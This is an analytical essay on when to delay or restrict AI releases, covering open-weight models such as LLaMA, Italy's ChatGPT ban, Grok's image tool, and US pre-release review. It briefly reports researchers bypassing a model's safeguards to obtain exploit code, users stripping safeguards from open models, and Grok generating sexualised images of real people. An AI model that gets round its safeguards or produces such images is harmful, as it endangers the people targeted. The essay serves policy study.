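Adoption starts slowly and accelerates as people grow confident. A technology that improves faster takes longer to spread, although its adoption starts earlier. Faster improvement makes a possible disaster more damaging, and it makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less by comparison. The size of this effect depends heavily on the example's figures, in which future output counts for 4% less each year, barely more than the 3.8% by which the technology improves. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the technology's output there, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

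In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would ideally tax each sector according to the harm it could do to others. Where that is impractical, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

This argument supports introducing AI gradually over decades, but it gives little support to a six-month pause. In the example, half a year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that one is coming from 20% to only 19.6%. The model also covers the use of a technology, whereas FLI wanted companies to pause training new versions of it.

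The most questionable assumption is that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. They also admit that early use might teach more, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. Bing's chatbot is some evidence that a limited release can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. Microsoft's tests didn't catch how it behaved in long conversations, but users let in from a waiting list exposed this within days, well before everyone had access.

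Other economists have reached different conclusions by asking different questions. Acemoglu and Lensman summarise a 2023 paper by Charles Jones, in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. Whether to use AI then depends mainly on how averse people are to risk and whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve their lives. If there is, people who are already rich gain little from faster growth and should hesitate to risk their lives for it.

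In a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, existential risk rises as an economy grows, then falls once society is rich enough to do sufficient research on protecting itself. Slower growth could then be more dangerous because it prolongs the risky middle period. Neither model includes learning about the risk over time, so neither can be used to estimate the value of a pause to learn.

### Resilience instead of restriction

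Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such calculations can guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI have no sound basis. An insurer can count past car accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen, and forecasts often differ by orders of magnitude. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, p and L in the example above are little more than guesses.

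They also think precaution suits AI poorly because the risks are hard to find before people use a system; that is, q is low. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands would be hard to enforce, since the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It would also leave everyone exposed if one of those systems failed or leaked.

Narayanan and Kapoor would instead have governments invest in resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Many of their proposals should help however AI develops, including early warning systems, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. Others, such as encouraging openly available models, would strengthen defenders if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend these too, but cautiously and with readiness to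 change course.

The journalist Derek Thompson admired the essay but asked, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), what would happen if it was wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan understood him to support letting the government stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that such restrictions burden toolmakers and ordinary users to stop a few criminals, and tend to expand. They noted that the American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. The government later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

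They estimated that openly available models were only months behind the best private ones, so restricting access to the private ones could delay misuse by only months. They would rather strengthen the points where an attack has to pass through the physical world, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would also catch a bioterrorist who had never used AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the most detailed reply. The forecasting group expects AI to begin improving itself within ten years, and doubts that ordinary defences would hold against systems much more capable than people. It adds that giving the defenders more AI would not help if that AI also had hostile aims.

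The AI Futures Project's most persuasive point is that treating great uncertainty as evidence of safety is a mistake. It thinks some people made this mistake in early March 2020, when they played down COVID-19 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading outside China as it had in Wuhan. The comparison somewhat favours the group's side, since pandemics had happened before and an AI takeover never has. But it does show that the lack of a reliable probability is no reason to assume the probability is zero. Despite their disagreement, the group counts Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", because both sides want transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

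Some readers accept the policies without accepting the premise. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's strangeness makes it more urgent to build up defences. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare now so they can still choose later, when they know more. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell identifies a limitation closer to Gebru's concerns, which is that the argument against restriction doesn't extend to laws on harms that today's AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

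Resilience can also be a reason to wait. Suppose a delay in the two-period example reveals nothing, but gives hospitals and power companies time to strengthen their defences, which cuts the eventual loss by a fraction r. Waiting is then better when prL is greater than B. With the original numbers, the preparations would have to prevent more than half the loss. Kapoor and Narayanan accept something close to this. They think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run.

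The difficulty for them is that someone has to do the preparing, which they acknowledge takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. They also acknowledge that the American government is bad at all of these and that its record on resilience so far has been "underwhelming". A government can order one company to hold back a model far more quickly than it can secure thousands of hospitals.

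## Meta's Llama and releases that cannot be undone

On 24 February 2023, between Google's announcement of Bard and OpenAI's release of GPT-4, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. OpenAI and Google did not share the weights of their best models, but Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. It approved each applicant separately, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta argued in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that few outsiders had full access to large models, and that this was holding back work on faults such as bias and false statements.

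A week later somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public. Meta admitted that some people had tried to get round the approval process but defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but open to every malicious person who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly argued that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers would obey the licence.

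Each approved researcher received a complete copy, so one careless or defiant recipient was enough to leak the model. If each recipient had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the weights on, the chance of a leak would be 0.4% with four recipients, the number of universities that studied the larger versions of GPT-2, and about 63% with 1,000. Solaiman considers approval an unreliable safeguard for any downloadable model, though she thinks it still creates a barrier. Stability AI had already lost control of the timing of a release in 2022, when the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the model's hosted release.

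### The senators' letter, Llama 2 and the protest

In a letter dated 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the leak had been predictable. They wrote that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" and that its documents on LLaMA contained little about preventing abuse. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's computers. Meta could then have cut off anyone who misused it, though researchers would have had less freedom to study the model's internals.

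As evidence, the senators described asking both models for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and begs for money. ChatGPT refused, and LLaMA wrote it. The comparison was a little unfair, because ChatGPT was a finished product and LLaMA was a raw model that had not been trained to refuse requests, but Meta had chosen to distribute it in that state.

The senators also conceded a good deal to the other side, including that open models let more people find and fix flaws and could stop a few corporations dominating the field. Even so, experts told VentureBeat that the letter was a threat to open-source AI. ("Open source" is the companies' usual phrase. Many people think it should also require open training data and fewer restrictions on use.)

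Six weeks later Meta published the weights of Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) wrote of this open release that "we believe it's safer," because thousands of developers could test the model and help fix the problems they found. Meta had prepared more carefully this time by training a conversational version for safety, paying outsiders to attack it, and writing a policy that forbade certain uses. But it also published a version without the safety training, and it could not see whether people running the models on their own machines obeyed the policy.

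On 29 September protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco. The notice in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) called the publication of weights "irreversible proliferation" and demanded that Meta stop. The organisers were concerned about more capable future models, and many people who worry about AI did not think Llama 2 itself was very dangerous. Others replied that openness was the only way to ensure trust in the technology, according to an IEEE Spectrum report reposted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*.

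### Why open weights are the strictest test

A company that hosts its model can fix some problems after release, as Microsoft did when it shortened Bing's conversations for every user within ten days. Once a company publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with each version of GPT-2, it can no longer change every copy, so any risks it failed to understand at release remain in the copies people have downloaded.

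Even when the developer offers a corrected version, someone who finds the fault useful will keep the old one. People can also remove a model's safeguards. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American government's telecommunications agency, notes that this takes far less skill and money than training a model from scratch. Anyone can then share the altered copy. Tests of a model's built-in refusals therefore reveal little about what it will do once someone has removed them.

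Open release also weakens the argument that companies learn by releasing. OpenAI can look at how people use ChatGPT, but Meta can't see how people use Llama on their own computers. It depends on outsiders to report what they find, which criminals won't do. An open release also clearly fails one of van de Poel's conditions for an acceptable experiment on society, that the experimenter must be able to stop it.

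A model's size used to provide some practical control over it after release. NTIA observed that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose owners can respond to a legal request. This control is getting weaker. In October 2026 Meta published a model that runs on two of Apple's desktop computers, even though it has 816 billion parameters, more than 12 times as many as the largest LLaMA.

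### The case for publishing anyway

Outsiders need weights for some of the most useful safety research. To find out how a model produces an answer, researchers have to examine and change its internals, which they can't do through a chat window. Without open models, most of this work would happen inside the companies that sell the models, which would decide what to publish. NTIA lists other defensive uses, such as programs that security researchers have built by adapting open models to detect cyberattacks.

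Privacy is a more everyday benefit. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to an AI company, and a bank can do the same with customer accounts.

Open models can also serve people the big companies neglect. Meta trained LLaMA on text in 20 widely spoken languages, concentrating on those written in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A university in Bangladesh could train an open model further on Bengali for a small fraction of the cost of building one. The largest models need expensive hardware, so poorer countries get less from them, but small models run on ordinary laptops.

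Another argument for open models is that they keep power from concentrating. If three or four companies own all the capable models, they can set the prices, decide what everyone else's software may do, and cut off a customer or a country. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number" of companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Irreversibility is an advantage here, because no company or government can take an open model away from the people who rely on it.

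These benefits don't all require the newest models. A hospital that wants summaries of its notes can probably use last year's model, and so can many researchers, so a delay would do them fairly little harm. But the argument that free models limit the power of the leading companies applies only to models nearly as good as those companies' own, and people understand the risks of those models least.

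### Marginal risk

Defenders of open models often reply to frightening examples by pointing out that the same information is on the internet. The concept of marginal risk makes this reply precise. It is the risk an open model adds beyond that already posed by search engines, closed models and existing open models.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 would-be fraudsters, 100 can write a convincing scam email with a search engine, 140 can with a closed chatbot whose refusals they get round, and 150 can with an open model. The open model helps write all 150 scams, but a law against open models would prevent only ten, because the other 140 could be written without one.

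President Biden asked for advice on open weights in an executive order of October 2023. NTIA, which stands for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, answered in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are open than when they are closed.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
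3. It comes from future open models, over and above those already published, because a restriction can do little about weights that are already out.

NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and that anyone making such a weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It was less sure about cyberattacks, and thought the largest extra risk in the near term was probably better phishing and similar deception. It concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government watch for warning signs, measure how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and be ready to restrict access. Alan Davidson, the agency's head, told PBS that the report was "a more balanced view" than the strong narrative about risk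 a year earlier.

The test has a weakness when models keep improving. If ten successive open models each enable ten more scams than the last, together they add 100, though no single release adds more than ten. The final stage of OpenAI's GPT-2 release raised the same problem. NTIA partly anticipated it, and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

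The agency also acknowledged that evidence good enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had published the dangerous model. A restriction would then come too late for that model. Marginal risk is a sensible way to measure harm, but using it to decide which releases to permit puts the burden of proof on those who want to wait, the reverse of what the Future of Life Institute asked for in its letter.

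### What harm researchers have measured

Much of the early research did not compare the risk from open models with the risk that existed without them. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI policy, criticised an MIT study of open models and biological weapons because it did not check what people could have found by searching the web. The institute's researchers proposed a sequence of questions borrowed from computer security: what the threat is, what risk and defences exist without open models, what risk open models add (the marginal risk), how easily society can defend itself against the added risk, and what the answer assumes. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls the evidence of marginal risk "quite limited".

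Sexual images of real people are the clearest harm, because people have used Stable Diffusion to make them and can switch off its filters on their own computers. Even for this harm, the figures are poor. The senators wrote that pornographic deepfakes "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time", but in the article they cited, 96% was the share of online deepfake videos that were pornographic. The article also dates from 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion existed. Open image generators have since made such material easier to produce, but the figure can't show how much they have added.

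The evidence for fraud is thinner. Three months after the leak, the senators cited people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, but wrote only that it was "easy to imagine" spammers adopting it. A year later, NTIA reported that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details. Barracuda estimates that AI writes about half of detected spam, but that figure covers text from any model, open or hosted.

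Evidence of misuse is thin partly because the models are open. When criminals misuse a hosted chatbot, its owner can find the accounts, count them and publish the number, but nobody keeps such records for open models. Finding little evidence is therefore less reassuring than it would be for ChatGPT, although it still counts against predictions that Llama 2 would quickly cause a disaster.

NTIA's 2024 finding on weapons is also too old to describe the models of 2026. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues reported, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They added safeguards, which a company can maintain if it hosts the model but not if it publishes the weights. Open models have since passed those systems in general ability. That doesn't prove that they give dangerous help, because a developer can try to weaken a model's knowledge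 of a subject before publishing it.

### The dispute in 2026

By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese, and some months behind the best closed American ones. Meta had become more cautious. In July 2025 Zuckerberg said the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. It also developed a closed model, Muse Spark, after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*, a New York Times story published in the Oman Observer. Meta had both safety and commercial reasons to keep the weights private, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

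In July 2026 Chinese start-ups released open models that seemed to threaten the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic raised concerns about such models with American regulators, while the chip maker Nvidia and others opposed restrictions. On 10 August Zuckerberg joined the debate with a 6,500-word essay. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss. He argued that any policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could help foreign rivals. He also opposed restricting foreign open models (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*, 2026) and wanted Washington to make it easier for American ones to compete.

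Meta promised to publish a version of Muse Spark within weeks, and did so a little over nine weeks later, on 15 October. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be open, and tested it against Meta's own thresholds for severe risks. Meta kept its stronger new model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This is a kind of staged release, in which Meta keeps its newest model on its own computers and lets others download an older one.

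Critics say that proposals to restrict open weights protect incumbents. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and a free model of similar quality threatens that business. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2023 that licensing, and liability for harm done with a model, would fall hardest on open developers. A company that hosts its model can limit its liability by monitoring its users, but an open developer would be liable for harm done by users it can't monitor.

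The charge is a fair reason to examine the companies' evidence closely, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong. The other side has interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Meta gains when its rivals' main product becomes free. Being unable to see users is also an odd defence, since it is much of what makes open models risky.

A more practical objection is that an American restriction would not remove Chinese models from the internet. Meta itself describes Muse Spark Open only as the most capable *American* open model. Judged by marginal risk, it adds little to what anyone could already download. Chinese developers can make the same argument about their next model whenever an American one is ahead, so neither country's companies have much reason to stop first.

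The gap between closed and open models can still give governments time to prepare, because open models will probably have a dangerous ability some months after a closed model shows it. In 2024, NTIA recommended measuring the gap for this reason. Governments only get this warning if the companies with closed models test for the ability and tell someone what they find.

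## Governments that stop a release, from Italy's ChatGPT order to the American bills of 2026

A government can order the owner of a hosted model to switch it off. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in the country, four months after launching it.

The order relied on the European Union's general privacy law, the GDPR. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no evident legal basis for gathering so much of it to train a model. The law also requires personal data to be accurate, but ChatGPT made false statements about real people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. Ten days before the order, a software bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations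 and exposed some subscribers' payment details.

In April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do to return, and service resumed on the 28th. By then OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data. It gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and offered to delete false statements about people, since it could not reliably correct them. Italian users had to confirm that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said this was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period, and appealed. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

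None of the changes of April 2023 made the model itself safer, because privacy law does not require that. It requires a company to have a lawful reason to use people's data and to tell them about it. The model's ability to write phishing emails, for example, would not have affected whether OpenAI complied, but training it on copied web pages could have. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, so the Garante used the law it had. In van de Poel's terms, the order gave people more information about the experiment and a way to withdraw from part of it, which was more than anyone else had obtained from OpenAI by then.

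### A month without ChatGPT

The block was sudden and affected one country, so economists could compare Italy with its neighbours to see what people lost.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, of Monash University in Australia, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy, which removes the effect of anything that affected all the countries at once but not of an event that affected only Italy that week. Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days after the order and then recovered.

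Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Italy with a weighted average of other countries that had previously behaved like it. Searches for ways round the block rose, as did the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. They concluded that people quickly got round the ban but lost working time doing it. The recovery in GitHub activity may also mean that some programmers managed well enough without ChatGPT, and GitHub records can't show which explanation is right.

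Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code after losing ChatGPT. Experienced programmers did worse on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been accepting bad suggestions that they then had to repair. Whatever the reason, the headline figure of a 50% loss is a poor guide to what the average programmer lost.

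Investors seemed to think the ban was expensive. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues sorted Italian listed companies by how much of their work a language model could affect. During the ban, the shares of the more exposed companies returned about 9% less than those of the less exposed ones.

That is far more than the loss of a chatbot for a month would explain. Suppose ChatGPT raised a company's profits by 10%, and investors valued the company at 15 times its annual profits. Losing the tool for one month would reduce the company's value by less than 0.1%. Investors may have feared a much longer ban, or a regulator that would be hostile to every later AI product. Something else may also have hurt the same companies that month, which is hard to rule out with a few hundred listed firms and a single event.

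Together, the two pairs of results show that some people get around a national block on a hosted chatbot, and that the harm the block causes depends heavily on how long people expect it to last. Neither pair measures the value of what the Garante was trying to protect, so they can't settle whether the order was worthwhile.

### Grok and a danger that everyone knew about

In late December 2025, X (formerly Twitter) let users edit any picture on the site with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. People immediately asked Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly.

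The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million. The figure for children rests on about 100 images in that sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by about 20% in either direction. The group did not establish how many of the three million images showed real people who had not agreed, though even a small fraction would mean a very large number of victims.

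Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026, and the Philippines followed within days. Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations that month. xAI first limited image editing on X to paying subscribers, which a British government spokesman called insulting to victims. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, including for subscribers. The three Asian governments lifted their blocks within weeks, after assurances from the company. Reuters reporters who then tested Grok still obtained sexualised images from 45 of 55 requests, including some in which they told Grok that the subject had not consented.

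The risk was foreseeable. People had been making such images with Stable Diffusion for three years, and in August 2025 xAI's own video generator had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift for a Verge reporter who had not asked for nudity. A tester with one photograph could have found the fault in a minute. Waiting for more research would not have helped, but taking a few more weeks to build the restrictions that xAI announced in January would have prevented much of the harm.

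The authorities also had more suitable laws than the Garante had, since many countries already banned sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. But they acted after the images were public, when nobody could remove every copy.

### Washington asks to see models first

The American government had been testing some models before release since 2024, and in 2026 the White House began to influence when companies released them. President Trump had promised the industry less regulation, but in April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

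The order set up a voluntary review in these steps:

1. Officials develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
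4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order's original draft allowed 90 days. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over fears for American competitiveness, and the final version cut the period to 30 days. The order also expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The tests it describes cover only hacking, so a model could go through them without anyone checking whether it helps with biological weapons or harms lonely users.

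Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave a few organisations that defend computer systems access to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government used export controls to forbid all foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

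Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the directive. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it find flaws in software and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that when it repeated the exercise, every other model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

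If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its product back, so its claim needs outside confirmation, but government testers could easily check the comparison. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to such bypasses, and that the same standard would halt nearly every new release.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests for help with code more often. The company also promised the government more access to future models before release.

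OpenAI wanted to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the group at about 20 companies, each approved by the government. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials agreed to a general release on 8 July.

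### Is the review voluntary?

The administration finished the detailed framework for the review in August but kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) could not establish which models the framework covered.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that companies cannot treat the review as optional after what happened to Fable 5. It warns that a president could give his own party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a model that competes with his family's investments. The conservative-leaning James Madison Institute similarly fears that a government standing between a company and its revenue can demand concessions,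 which might begin with safety and extend to what a chatbot may say.

Both groups are warning about what could happen, and neither shows that the administration has made such a demand. But secrecy makes abuse hard to detect, and a company whose next model awaits approval has good reason not to complain.

The legal basis is weak too. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the president could not create a mandatory licence without a statute, and predicted that the courts would stop any attempt. The government avoided that problem with Fable 5 by using export controls. Like the Garante, it used a law written for another purpose. Because that law fit poorly, an order about foreigners also took the model away from Americans.

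### Three bills

Members of Congress have proposed writing this kind of review into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | By what standard | Main power |
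|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | The government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator's approval for each advanced model | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | The commerce secretary can block a release, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |

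The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, is closest to the approval of medicines, because a company could not release a model without the regulator's approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could go ahead unless the government intervened. The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, which is usually the case, because the MONITOR Act would then tend to delay a release that the FRONTIER Act would tend to allow.

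Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model earlier, before the company used it internally, when outsiders may not know that it exists. The regulator could also require human oversight of AI research, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI development. Developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties, which should discourage them from cutting corners as they race competitors.

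The bill's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users in its first 12 months.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that otherwise praised the bill, said the first version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since removed such limits on stronger state laws. Obernolte, her Republican partner, has not joined the revised bill, though she says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican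 backer, Celeste Maloy.

None of the three bills had become law by 6 December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other, earlier AI bills had passed committees by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed lapse when Congress's term ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in a Congress under Democratic control.

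For now the government relies on promises. On 30 September six companies signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits, described as "morally binding" in the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that breaks it faces embarrassment, but no law forces the company to withdraw a model. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

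### The comparison with aircraft

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a binding law. He wants the government to treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aeroplanes, with technical tests and the power to block or reverse a release. Qualified third parties would test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government would license and inspect these testers or run the tests itself.

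Amodei explains the timing with Collingridge's dilemma. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Detailed rules might have missed the real dangers, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules. He leaves open the possibility that governments would later treat the most powerful systems more like nuclear material than like aircraft.

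The comparison with aircraft certification supports an independent check on AI, but that check would be less reliable, because AI developers can't yet give a regulator the kind of estimate of the chance of disaster that aircraft makers must. Aircraft certification can also fail. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

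Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. As Amodei describes it, the government could block a model only over the four risks he lists, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

Protection against arbitrary decisions makes sense after the Fable 5 order, which arrived on a Friday evening with no details of the concern. But the list of four risks is narrow. A regulator could not have used it to stop Grok's image tool, and it leaves out harm to people who come to rely on a chatbot for company. It would also exclude any unforeseen danger that didn't fall under one of the four risks.

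### Delay, weak tests and foreign rivals

Approval takes time, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how good the tests are. In another example with invented numbers, a model is useful for 12 months, each worth 1, and has a 1% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a loss of 400. Releasing it at once is worth 12 − 4 = 8. A one-month review leaves 11 months of use and is worth 7 + 3.89q, where q is the fraction of dangerous models it catches. The review is therefore better than immediate release if it catches more than about 26% of them.

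Good tests require people and equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for a testing regime, says that a testing requirement can be enforced only to the extent that the government's testing centre keeps up with new models. The blueprint relied on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch. Because there are only about five leading laboratories, the institute thinks government testers might be faster and more independent.

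Private testing also makes it easier for large companies to gain undue influence over the system. If developers choose and pay their assessors, as companies do with financial auditors, a strict assessor may lose customers. Large developers can spread the cost of approval over enormous sales, but a small rival may not be able to afford it. Exempting models trained with little computing power, as Amodei proposes, would protect most small firms, though not one trying to catch up with the leaders. Government evaluators working inside a company would avoid the payment problem, but after a few years beside the same engineers, they may come to share the company's views.

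*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the geopolitical forecasting company Stratfor, raises the objection that American limits on releases could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. The size of this effect depends on how long the limits last. The best open Chinese models are some months behind the American leaders, so a 30-day review would use up part of that lead. If the government permanently blocked a release, American customers would go without the model, and a Chinese developer might publish one with similar abilities a few months later. Software companies could use those months to repair the flaws the Chinese model would find, but only if they had access to a model good enough to find them first.

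## GPT-4o and harm discovered after release

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that worked with text, images and speech, and made it the standard model in ChatGPT. The company had tested it for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and found no reason to withhold it. People have since blamed GPT-4o for a different kind of harm, which comes from long, friendly conversations with users in distress.

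### One week in the spring of 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring catastrophic risk before a release. According to a July 2024 Washington Post report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people said safety staff felt pressed to finish in time for a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers squeezed the work into a week, and OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began.

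A member of the testing team gave the newspaper a milder account. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with executives that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

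The two accounts agree on most of the facts. The fallback was a sensible precaution, but it also meant OpenAI would launch something on the chosen date whatever the tests found.

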